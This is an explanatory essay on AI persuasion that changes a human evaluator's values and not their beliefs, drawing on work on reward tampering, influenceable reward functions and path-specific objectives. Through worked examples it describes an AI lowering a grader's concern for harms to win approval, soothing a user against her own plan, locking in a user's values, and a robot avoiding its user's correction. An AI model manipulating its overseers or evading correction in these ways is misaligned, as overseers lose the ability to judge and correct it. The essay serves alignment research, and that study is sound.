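# Persuasion that changes an evaluator's values rather than beliefs

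## How persuasion can change the standard it is judged by

Developers of AI systems often rely on human evaluators to judge a system's work. An evaluator reads a summary, a piece of code or a plan, along with any explanation the system offers, and then approves it, rejects it or scores it. This feedback determines what happens to the work, and in many training methods it also shapes the system. Good reward functions, the formulas that turn an outcome into a number for the system to maximise, are hard to write by hand. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that developers therefore often train them from human feedback. A system with such a reward function does better when evaluators approve of its work.

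An explanation can help an evaluator see what the work does, or it can win approval that the evaluator would have withheld with a better view of the facts. A natural way to tell these apart is to compare the evaluator's verdict with the one they would reach if fully informed. The explanation passes this test if it brings the two verdicts closer together and fails if it moves them further apart. But the informed verdict also depends on what the evaluator cares about, and an explanation can change that too. When it does, it changes both the evaluator's verdict and the standard used to judge that verdict.

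A belief is what the evaluator takes to be true, expressed here as a probability. A value is how much something matters to the evaluator for its own sake, expressed here as a weight in the verdict. The informed judgment is the verdict the evaluator would reach with true beliefs and a given set of values. Under the accuracy criterion, persuasion is legitimate if it moves the evaluator's verdict closer to their informed judgment. The problem is that the criterion does not specify which set of values to use.

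### The informed verdict as a test

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a version of the accuracy criterion for AI. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has all the publicly available information relevant to her choice and enough time to think, given its difficulty. He defines deception the same way, with beliefs in place of behaviour. Neither definition depends on the speaker's intentions, which is useful when the speaker is an AI whose mental states are in dispute. Both can also apply to literally true statements, since a speaker can mislead with a one-sided selection of truths.

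The conditions are only "semi" ideal because Tarsney wants a standard that an experimenter could approximate with real people. He does not assume that the informed person reasons well, or even that she draws the right conclusion from the records she is given. He also wants to avoid paternalism, so his standard leaves the choice of ends to the listener. If speech counted as manipulative only when it led people to act against their true interests or the moral good, someone would have to decide what those are, and an AI could exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise for the listener's own sake without its speech counting as manipulative.

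Applied directly, the test compares what people choose initially, what they choose after exposure to the AI's output, and what they endorse in the closest approximation to semi-ideal conditions that the experimenter can manage. Tarsney thinks this would take far too much work to do at scale, thousands of working hours for a single model, and proposes automated systems that flag misleading statements and supply context. The three-way comparison still defines what those systems are supposed to achieve.

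Tarsney's definition refers to the choices a person would endorse, but it doesn't specify whether she has the values she held before the AI spoke or the values she holds afterwards. This gap is easy to miss because the definition of deception has it to a lesser degree. The evidence about whether a bridge will hold is the same whatever she cares about, but her answer to whether it should open depends on how she weighs delay against injury. An experimenter has to settle which values to use, because the order of the experiment otherwise determines them, even if nobody intended it to. People who go through the informed condition after talking to the AI bring the values the conversation left them with, while people who never talked to it bring their old ones.

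### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

A well-known source for the contrast between beliefs and values is *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), in which Charles Leslie Stevenson wanted to explain what people are doing when they argue over whether something is good. He distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, one person accepts a claim that the other denies. In a disagreement in interest, one person favours something, the other disfavours it, and neither is content to leave the other's interest unchanged. His book *Ethics and Language* (1944) calls the second kind "disagreement in attitude", the name now commonly used. A note in *Facts and Values* (1963), a later collection of his essays, explains that he changed the word only to make it clearer.

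Stevenson thought that disagreement in attitude usually occurs together with disagreement in belief. In his example of a wage dispute, the union and the company disagree in attitude because the union wants higher pay and the company does not. They may also disagree about how far living costs have risen or what the company can afford. Settling those facts may end the dispute, since attitudes are often, in Stevenson's phrase, "functions of beliefs". A child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. The child's attitude to the coal has changed, though the child cares about pain as much as before.

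That example shows why an attitude in Stevenson's sense is broader than a value as defined above. An attitude is any disposition to be for or against a thing, and it can change because a belief changed. A value is the part of an attitude that beliefs don't account for. To argue that there is such a part, Stevenson imagines two men who disagree about a public dole, meaning state payments to the unemployed. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. He says they might still disagree after discovering every consequence the dole would have, because the quarrel came from their temperaments and not from a lack of facts. In an essay written in 1941, he called it logically possible that two people who shared all their beliefs, and had made no errors, would still disagree in attitude, but he declined to say how likely this was.

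If it is even logically possible for full information to leave a person's verdict open, the accuracy criterion is incomplete, because "the verdict she would reach if fully informed" has no single answer until someone specifies the values. This applies to one person at different times as well as to two people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson understood a person's uncertainty about a moral question as a kind of disagreement with oneself. After a persuasive conversation, an evaluator can disagree with her earlier self in belief, in attitude or in both.

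When the dole argument reaches an impasse, the sympathetic man can still try to change his opponent's temperament by presenting the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to feel for them. Stevenson described this as "persuasive, not empirical or rational", but refused to look down on it because he thought personalities grow only by such contact with others. A blanket ban on changing people's values would therefore rule out much that most people welcome, which is one reason the problem has no simple solution.

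Stevenson also described a way to change attitudes without saying anything false. Words carry feeling as well as description, and he called this feeling their emotive meaning. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" can describe the same woman, but only the first invites contempt. Similarly, an AI reporting on its own work could describe the same fault to one reader as a breach of users' trust and to another as an edge case. Even if it gave both readers the same probability for the fault, they could care about it to different degrees.

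Another of Stevenson's arguments applies to the accuracy criterion. He considered defining "X is good" as "most people would approve of X if they knew its nature and consequences", and rejected the definition. He argued that once the facts are known, only counting who approves remains, and someone of aristocratic outlook would deny that an informed majority's approval settles what is good. The definition treats a democratic ideal as if it were part of the word's meaning. This objection applies only partly to the accuracy criterion, which defines no moral term and relies on one person's informed approval instead of a majority's. But deciding whose informed approval counts is still a value judgment, and when one person has held two sets of values in turn, the choice is between the earlier person and the later one.

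### A grader and a software release

A small example shows how much hangs on that decision. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a record of a real review. A grader at a software company decides whether a release can go out, and an AI system that wrote much of the code explains the release to the grader. The grader's score is

score = 6 − w·p

where 6 stands for the benefits of the release, p is the grader's probability that it will cause some particular harm, and w is the weight the grader gives to that harm. The grader approves if the score is positive.

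At the start, the weight w is 40 and the estimated probability of harm p is 0.10, so the score is 6 − 4 = +2 and the grader approves. The true probability of harm is 0.20. With that probability and the same weight, the score would be 6 − 8 = −2 and the grader would reject. That rejection is the grader's informed judgment, and its score is 4 lower than the actual score.

Suppose the AI explains the risk honestly and the grader's probability rises to 0.18. The score falls to −1.2 and the gap shrinks to 0.8. The grader now rejects the release, as a fully informed grader would. The explanation rates well on the accuracy criterion, as it should.

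Suppose the AI tries to change w instead of p. It might dwell on how quickly users forget such incidents, or describe the harm in unemotional language, until the grader cares half as much about it. With w at 20 and p still at 0.10, the score is 6 − 2 = +4. Whether this counts as progress depends on which informed judgment it is compared with. The fixed baseline is the informed judgment computed with the values the evaluator held before the persuasion. That judgment is −2, so the gap has grown from 4 to 6 and the conversation fails the test. The moving baseline uses whatever values the evaluator has afterwards. With w at 20 and the true probability of 0.20, it is 6 − 4 = +2, so the gap has shrunk from 4 to 2 and the conversation passes.

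The table adds two more extreme changes of weight to these cases.

| What the AI does | w | p | Score | Gap, fixed baseline | Gap, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 0.10 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains the risk honestly | 40 | 0.18 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halves the weight | 20 | 0.10 | +4 | 6 | 2 |
| Cuts the weight to a fifth | 8 | 0.10 | +5.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Removes the weight | 0 | 0.10 | +6 | 8 | 0 |

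### Why caring less looks like knowing more

The pattern in the last column is general. Write q for the true probability of harm. The grader's actual score is 6 − w·p and the informed score with the same weight is 6 − w·q. Subtract one from the other and the 6 cancels, which leaves

moving gap = w · |q − p|

The gap is the error in the grader's belief multiplied by w, how much the grader cares about the thing in question. An AI can shrink the gap by teaching the grader something true, which brings p closer to q. It can also lower w without teaching the grader anything, improving its measured accuracy by making the grader care less about whatever the grader gets wrong. At w = 0 the gap is zero however wrong the belief is, because a grader who does not mind the harm would approve at any probability.

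Cutting the weight shrinks the gap as much as cutting the error in p by the same factor. The honest explanation cut the error from 0.10 to 0.02, a fifth of its original size, which reduced the gap to 0.8. Cutting the weight to a fifth also reduces the gap to 0.8. Measured against the moving baseline, the two are equally good persuasion, even though the grader who hears the explanation knows roughly how dangerous the release is and rejects it, while the grader whose weight was cut is as mistaken as before and approves it enthusiastically.

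The fixed baseline keeps the missing part in view. If w₀ is the original weight, the difference between the new score and the old informed score, for a grader who underestimates the harm and comes to care less about it, splits into two terms:

fixed gap = w · (q − p) + (w₀ − w) · q

With the halved weight, the two terms are 2 and 4, which add up to the 6 in the table. The first term measures how far the grader's beliefs are from the facts, and the second measures how far the grader's attitudes have moved from their earlier ones. The moving baseline omits the second term.

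Dropping it has a practical consequence that the size of the gap does not show. In the halved-weight case, the grader approves both before and after the conversation, but learning the truth has a different effect. Before the conversation, learning that the real probability was 0.20 would have turned approval into rejection. Afterwards, it only lowers the score from +4 to +2, and the release still goes out. In this example, the grader would still approve after learning the real probability at any weight below 30. A test for changed decisions alone would not detect this difference on either baseline.

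The case is clearer when the grader has the facts right from the start. If p is 0.20 and w is 40, the score is −2 and the grader rejects the release. Halving w to 20 raises the score to +2 and reverses the decision. The moving gap is zero before and after the change because the grader never believes anything false. More information would not undo the reversal, because the grader already has all the relevant facts.

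Persuasion can also increase the moving gap. Suppose a vivid description of the harm makes the original grader care more about it, raising w from 40 to 60 while p stays at 0.10. The score drops to zero and the grader no longer approves the release, which is the decision they would have made at the outset with full information. But the moving gap rises from 4 to 6. By this measure, persuasion that makes people take a risk more seriously looks worse than silence unless it also corrects their estimate of the risk. A system under pressure to keep the gap small would have reason to leave evaluators somewhat indifferent to the harm.

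The comparison above measures each verdict against the informed judgment at the time. A stricter test would measure both verdicts against the informed judgment after the conversation, which would catch the halved weight but miss larger reductions. When the weight is halved, the later informed judgment is +2, the same as the grader's original score, so the persuasion moves the grader from a gap of 0 to a gap of 2. If the weight falls to 10 instead, the later informed judgment is +4 and the grader's new score is +5. The original score of +2 is then 2 away from the standard and the new score only 1 away, so the persuasion passes. In this example, the stricter test flags a moderate loss of concern but passes any change that takes the weight below about 13. This is arguably worse than a test that misses both, because it favours systems that change the grader's values more.

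An AI can have an incentive to lower w without setting out to corrupt anyone. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Lowering w meets this definition whenever the reward follows the grader's score, since a smaller weight means a higher score for any p above zero. Adding a reward for accuracy on the moving baseline does not help. In the example, honest explanation improved the grader's accuracy but reduced the AI's approval, while lowering the weight improved both. The algebra does not establish whether actual systems respond to such an incentive.

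*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change the reward function by which a person judges them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than holding her to the plan. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. The assistant could have soothed her by changing either her beliefs or her values. If it persuaded her that fast food is harmless, she has a false belief, which counts as an error under the accuracy criterion on either baseline as long as she still cares about her health. If it made her care less about her health while she still knew what fast food does, there is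 no error on the moving baseline. An observer who saw only her orders might have trouble telling which had happened, just as it might be hard to infer w and p separately from a grader's verdict.

People who think about this problem have gone in five directions.

- The evaluator's earlier values can serve as the standard, so that the AI gets no credit for an informed judgment it has itself shifted.
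- Designers can try to build systems that gain nothing by changing an evaluator's values, in the spirit of the work by Everitt and colleagues on agents with no instrumental goal to tamper with their own reward process.
- The standard can be the values the evaluator ends up with, or, more demandingly, every set of values the evaluator might come to hold, so that influence passes only if all of them favour it.
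- The test can turn on how the change came about, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning.
- Or one can deny that any principled line separates legitimate from illegitimate changes of value, and treat each verdict on persuasion as an expression of the judge's own values.

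## Judging by the values the evaluator held beforehand

The simplest answer is the fixed baseline. In the software-release example, it keeps the grader's original weight of 40, whatever the AI says.

One argument for using the evaluator's earlier values is that the AI had no hand in them. It helped to produce the later values, so judging by those would let it influence the standard for its own work. The earlier values may be careless or selfish, but the AI didn't put them there to get its work approved. By this standard, Alice's diet assistant failed her, because she asked for help with eating well and it helped her feel fine about eating badly.

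The other argument concerns incentives. If changing the grader's weight cannot change the standard, the AI earns no credit on the test by changing it. Everitt and colleagues work out a formal version of this for an AI whose reward function is a program that it could alter. A standard agent adds up the rewards that its reward function will give at each future time, so it can raise the total by altering the function. In an alternative design, which they trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, the agent scores every imagined future with the function it has now. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time, and k the present. The agent's objective changes from

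Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

and a later change in the settings adds nothing to the total.

This holds only if the agent plans as though it will keep using its current function. An agent that expects to act on a different function later has a reason to protect the current one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot whose reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks instead of diamonds. The user will correct the mistake if the robot passes by. A robot that anticipates the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores this possibility lets the correction happen and collects diamonds.

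The argument also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. That may be true of code that only the agent consults, but an evaluator's values affect the world because they help determine what the evaluator approves and does. This can give an AI a reason to change those values even when the standard stays fixed.

### Recording values before the AI speaks

A fixed baseline requires someone to record the evaluator's values before the AI makes its case. The grader could write the scoring formula down as a rubric, with the weight set at 40. After hearing from the AI, the grader supplies only a probability, and the rubric determines the verdict. An honest explanation that raises the probability to 0.18 still turns approval into rejection. A soothing explanation that leaves the grader half as worried about the harm doesn't affect the verdict, because the weight stays at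 40.

Guidelines offer less protection when annotators are free to depart from them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that annotation guidelines might return annotators to a common starting point before each new output. But annotators score an output after reading it, when it may already have changed their values, so Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary human-feedback training to scoring by a person's final values. Guidelines provide a fixed baseline only if the weights written in them determine the score.

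Even a binding rubric covers only the harms its writer thought of. If the AI's explanation brings up a new one, the grader has to weigh it on the spot, with the AI's description of it fresh in mind. Someone also has to interpret the rubric's wording. If "breach of users' trust" carries a weight of 40 and "edge case" a weight of 5, the AI can accept both weights and argue about which label fits.

The grader's weights can also come from choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. A standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each feature i a weight βᵢ such that

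ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ βᵢ · (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ describe the two patients on that feature. The larger the weight, the more a difference in that feature tilts the person's choice. These weights correspond to w in the grader's formula, and a researcher could estimate them before any AI got involved.

But a single estimate can be unreliable. In this study, 404 people completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each, over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons were repeated in every session. Although no AI tried to persuade them, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Instability on this scale could change the standard in the grader's case, because the informed judgment switches from approval to rejection at a weight of 30. An estimate of 28 on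 Monday and 40 on Thursday would give opposite standards.

A defender of the fixed baseline can accept this error. It arises before the AI speaks, so it has no particular tendency to favour the AI, and averaging several sessions should shrink its random part. With a moving baseline, the error goes in whichever direction the AI pushes.

Drawing on decades of research in psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so asking affects what they prefer. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Stated preferences also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran add that people have immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments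 and abstract values at the same time, and that answers given at one moment may misrepresent the more lasting ones. A tired grader's scores, for instance, may mostly reflect a wish to finish rather than the grader's lasting values.

If they are right, the grader may have no exact weight to record, and the baseline partly depends on who chose the questions. The argument from independence still holds as long as the questions don't come from the AI under review. A company that let the AI interview the grader and draft the rubric would lose the main advantage of fixing the baseline early.

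### A model in which the reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that shows what happens when an AI serves a person's earlier values over many steps. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing world, in which a single reward function scores everything that happens. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts:

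- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, each standing for a way the person might evaluate things;
- a set A of actions open to the AI;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together, given the present state, the present parameter and the AI's action;
- a reward function R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) for each parameter θ in Θ, which scores the step from one state to the next.

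The transition function is the important addition, because it lets an action change both the world and the person who will evaluate it. The same step can then have several scores, one for each θ, and the model does not specify which one counts.

A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation, and a policy is best for a given θ if it gives the highest expected total reward under that θ. If a single policy is best for every θ the person could come to have, the disagreement between those values makes no practical difference. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose whose evaluation the AI should serve.

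They illustrate this with Bob, who is either in his natural condition or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural condition. He scores each step as follows.

| Bob's values | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

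The natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best according to both rows of the table, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Scoring every step by the values Bob had at the start gives what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective. With θ₀ for those values and H for the number of steps, the AI maximises the expected value of

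R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ₀)

This works well if Bob starts out natural. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns −300, because his enthusiasm after conversion isn't counted. An AI that scored each step by Bob's values at that moment would convert him, accepting −100 at the first step to get 100 at each later one.

Initial reward differs slightly from the fixed baseline because θ covers everything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, including false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention that one could model beliefs separately and score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. If the initial values were also held fixed, this would match the informed judgment on a fixed baseline.

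### Lock-in

Now suppose that Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacted with him. By his initial values, showing him conspiracies for three steps earns 300 and doing nothing earns −300, so the AI keeps him as he is. If he returned to his natural condition and wanted to be left alone, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in when an AI "unnaturally" keeps a person in a particular evaluative state. They adapted the term from others, who used it for the entrenchment of a whole society's values.

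Their therapy chatbot example is closer to everyday use. At the outset, a user called Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The designers learn what he wants at that point and train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over long conversations. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

An AI can also keep someone's values fixed by preventing the experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which the human player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. At first, the player cares about delivering soup and not about putting onions in pots. A robot serving those initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when that would raise the team's score, because the player might come to enjoy it.

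Correcting a person's beliefs would sometimes avoid locking in their initial values. If Bob enjoys conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, he would stop wanting them once informed, and a fixed baseline with true beliefs would count against the AI for supplying the theories. That gives the accuracy criterion an advantage over plain initial reward. But a person can also start with a cruel or self-defeating value that doesn't depend on a factual mistake, and a fixed baseline protects that value as firmly as it protects Alice's plan to eat well.

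### When old values call for new ones

An AI that serves someone's old values may still change those values, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

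Derek's initial values imply that the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. After the change, Derek scores this life at −10 a step. The objective doesn't count these later scores, so nothing in it limits the harm to him, and Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases in which he is arbitrarily unhappy.

A defender could answer that Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted to pursue it anyway, so respecting his choices may mean helping him lead an unhappy life. This is a good reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep pushing him once he wants to stop, because by then only his earlier self was willing to be unhappy for the sake of poetry.

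Derek's values change as a side effect of the life he chose, but in another of their examples the AI changes a man's values as a means of satisfying them. The man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his initial values the result is perfect, and the score rises from −1 to 0. By his new values the same two units score −5. The example plainly violates the condition Everitt and colleagues set for a reward function, that it should not itself affect the world. The man's target determines how much he drinks, so an AI designed to satisfy his old target has an incentive to change it.

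The same thing can happen to the grader. The informed judgment on the fixed baseline is −2. Suppose the AI leaves the grader's mistaken estimate of 0.10 uncorrected and frightens the grader until the weight doubles to 80. The grader's score is now 6 − 80 × 0.10 = −2, so the fixed gap is zero, compared with 0.8 after the honest explanation. Frightening the grader therefore counts as better persuasion than informing them if we judge only by the size of the gap, even though the grader still has the facts wrong and now has different values as well.

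This happens because an error in belief and a change in value can cancel out. In the formula for the fixed gap, the belief term is 80 × 0.10 = 8 and the value term is (40 − 80) × 0.20 = −8. A tester would notice the problem by examining the two terms separately, or by using the grader's written rubric, which keeps the weight at 40 and still gives the mistaken +2. But a tester who only compared the grader's final score with what the earlier grader would have concluded on full information would find nothing wrong.

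These cases and their payoffs are invented. They show that serving earlier values can go wrong in these ways, but not how often it would.

### How long a baseline should last

An obvious fix for lock-in is to ask people about their values again from time to time. Carroll and colleagues examine a version where the AI consults the person's current values at every step and plans as if those values will last. This partly helps Derek, because the AI still steers him toward poetry while he is ambitious but stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. It doesn't help Bob after his conversion, because whenever the AI checks, he says he wants more conspiracy theories, and the AI provides them. Asking again helps people who come to regret their situation, but not those whose new values endorse it.

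The defender's best reply is that Bob and Derek have assistants that steer their lives, whereas an evaluator is only judging a piece of work. The evaluator's baseline therefore only has to stay fixed for one evaluation. The grader's weight of 40 has to hold from when the AI starts explaining the release until the verdict. After that, the grader can talk to users who suffered from the last bad release, reconsider how much the harm matters and write a new rubric. If the grader's values change for the better during the review, that change has to wait only until the next one.

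This reply seems right for a single, short review. Bob's lock-in requires an AI that acts on his values repeatedly, and one verdict on one release leaves little opportunity for that. The drawback is that the grader sometimes has to apply a weight they have just stopped believing in for good reasons.

Judging by the values the grader held beforehand works less well when the same grader and the same AI meet repeatedly. Suppose that each review leaves the grader caring 10% less about the harm, and that the grader writes a new rubric before the next one. The weight on the harm falls from 40 to 36, then to 32.4 and then to about 29.2. Each change is small, but after the third review the weight is below 30, so a fully informed grader would approve the release that the original grader would have rejected. Although each rubric was written before its review, the later ones reflected values that the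 AI had already changed.

An AI that optimises only for the current review gains nothing from this drift, though it may cause it by accident. If training adds up the AI's results over many reviews, the AI again has an incentive to change the grader's values. The settings are fixed within each review but change between reviews, so the AI is maximising Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) as before, with a whole review as each time step. Updating the rubric less often gives the AI fewer chances to benefit from such changes, but it also means that the grader's outdated values are used for longer.

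When developers use a grader's scores to train an AI, the values behind those scores also continue to shape the AI after the review is over. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that personal assistants that aim at the preferences they currently infer fail to allow for later changes in the user or in society, such as cultural drift and generational replacement. The kidney study found a small version of this problem within two weeks. Among participants whose answers and weights were both unstable, a model trained on a person's first session got worse at predicting their choices as the person made more comparisons.

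The argument from independence also weakens over time, because it assumes that the AI did not influence the evaluator's earlier values. A grader who has worked alongside AI systems for years may have no values that predate their influence, in which case "beforehand" means only before the latest conversation.

A company could detect a slow drift from 40 to 29 by keeping every old rubric and comparing the newest with the oldest. Explaining the drift is harder, since people's answers also change when no AI is persuading them. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell from their choices whether they were tired or had worked out what they thought. To isolate the AI's share of a change, the company would have to estimate how the grader's values would have developed if the AI had done nothing, which is the no-action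 baseline.

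## Removing the AI's incentive to change values

Using any baseline requires someone to choose a set of values. Another approach avoids that choice by removing the AI's incentive to change the grader's values. If the AI gains nothing by moving the grader's weight on the harm away from 40, it has no reason to try, and nobody has to decide whether 40, 29 or some other number is correct. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, recommend this for systems that could profit from manipulating people's preferences. They think it would be very hard to specify which preferences users ought to have, and they don't want an AI to have a reason to give users even the "right" ones.

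In this approach, designers instead use the no-action baseline to calculate a reward that the AI cannot raise by changing anyone's values.

### Paths from the AI's action to its reward

Feedback tampering is an AI's influence over how people train or update its reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. Influencing a grader is less conspicuous but can have a similar effect. By their definition, an AI tampers when it breaks one of the conditions under which users expected the reward function to turn out as intended. One such condition might be that graders score releases by their own concerns. Someone still has to specify these conditions, but that is easier than specifying the right weight.

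To find out whether an AI has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the AI's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the AI knows when it decides. The AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if the arrows lead from a decision to that variable and on to a reward. In the grader's case, where the score is 6 − w·p, there are two such paths:

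explanation → p → score

explanation → w → score

An explanation might also bore the grader. If boredom has no effect on the score, the AI gains nothing by causing or preventing it.

A missing path rules out an incentive, provided the diagram leaves out no arrows. A complete path shows only that there could be an incentive, because an arrow marks a possible influence and not its strength.

Besides an agent that scores the future with its current reward function, Everitt and colleagues describe one that predicts what reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds simulation, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. Under that policy, the user would have corrected the mistaken reward function, so the agent collects diamonds. It would gain nothing by avoiding the user or editing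 the function. But it could still gain by learning more about what the user would have wanted, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate people to find out.

### Scoring with values the AI did not affect

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate interference can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and an evaluator's values fit the description too. The designer divides the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the AI may influence freely. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected total reward U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the delicate part as that action would leave it. An agent with a path-specific objective instead maximises

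U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is a default action, such as saying nothing, and Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been under that default. This cuts the path from the action through Z to the reward and leaves the other paths in place.

In the grader's case, suppose w is delicate, p is robust, and the AI's reward is the grader's score. The AI can say nothing, soothe the grader, or fix a bug, which makes the harm less likely and lowers the grader's estimate to 0.06. The numbers are again invented.

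| What the AI does | w | p | Actual score | Score with w at its default of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0.10 | +2 | +2 |
| Soothes the grader | 20 | 0.10 | +4 | +2 |
| Fixes the bug | 40 | 0.06 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

An ordinary agent soothes the grader because soothing gets the highest actual score, +4. Under the path-specific objective, soothing scores no higher than silence, and the AI fixes the bug. The designer doesn't have to say that 40 is the right weight. If the grader had started at 25, the scores would differ, but the AI would still gain nothing by soothing.

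The AI can still raise its score by changing the grader's belief about p, the probability of harm. If it left the bug unfixed and convinced the grader that p was only 0.02, it would earn 6 − 40 × 0.02 = 5.2, which is more than it gets for fixing the bug. The designer could prevent this by calculating the score with the true probability, when someone can find it out. The designer could instead treat beliefs as delicate too, but then the AI would also gain nothing by explaining the risk honestly.

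Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default values. If the designer can simulate the whole system, the best way is to predict how values would develop under a trustworthy policy. A simpler way is to use a rule for how values usually change. The simplest is to keep them at a recorded starting point, which is the fixed baseline again, now used to calculate the AI's reward. If the AI's action can affect the estimate, even indirectly, the incentive returns. This could happen if the designer asked the grader after the conversation what they would have thought without it, because the conversation may have influenced their answer.

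A toy example in the same paper shows how such an agent behaves when the delicate part changes anyway. A simulated agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent, which calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, goes the long way and gets 1. If it also acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

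Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. It often is one when the AI has to deal with an obstacle on a path, but it is less welcome when a grader's values change. If the AI's reports happen to halve the grader's concern about a harm, and the designer starts the next review from the grader's present values, the AI will make use of the lower standard.

### Side effects without an incentive

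An AI that has no incentive to change values can still change them. Suppose the AI can also describe the bug fix in dry technical language. The grader follows the details better, so the estimated probability falls to 0.05. But the impersonal tone makes the harm seem less important, so w drops to 30. With w at its default, this report scores 6 − 40 × 0.05 = +4, compared with +3.6 for the plainer one, so the AI chooses the dry report. It gets no credit for lowering the weight, but nothing discourages it from doing so.

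The method is safe only if values are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be damaged by influence the AI has no incentive to exert. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. A grader who reads one AI's reports every working day has less of that protection.

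Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose articles and receive a reward of 1 for every click. Clicking makes users more likely to return, and seeing a topic makes them more interested in it. The networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Left alone, this process gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

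Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to influence what people like. When they compared the networks' scores, they replaced users' current tastes with one of three defaults: the users' starting tastes, the tastes a random recommender would have produced, or tastes generated by a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at each step. Across 100 runs, all three defaults reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the random recommender did marginally better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

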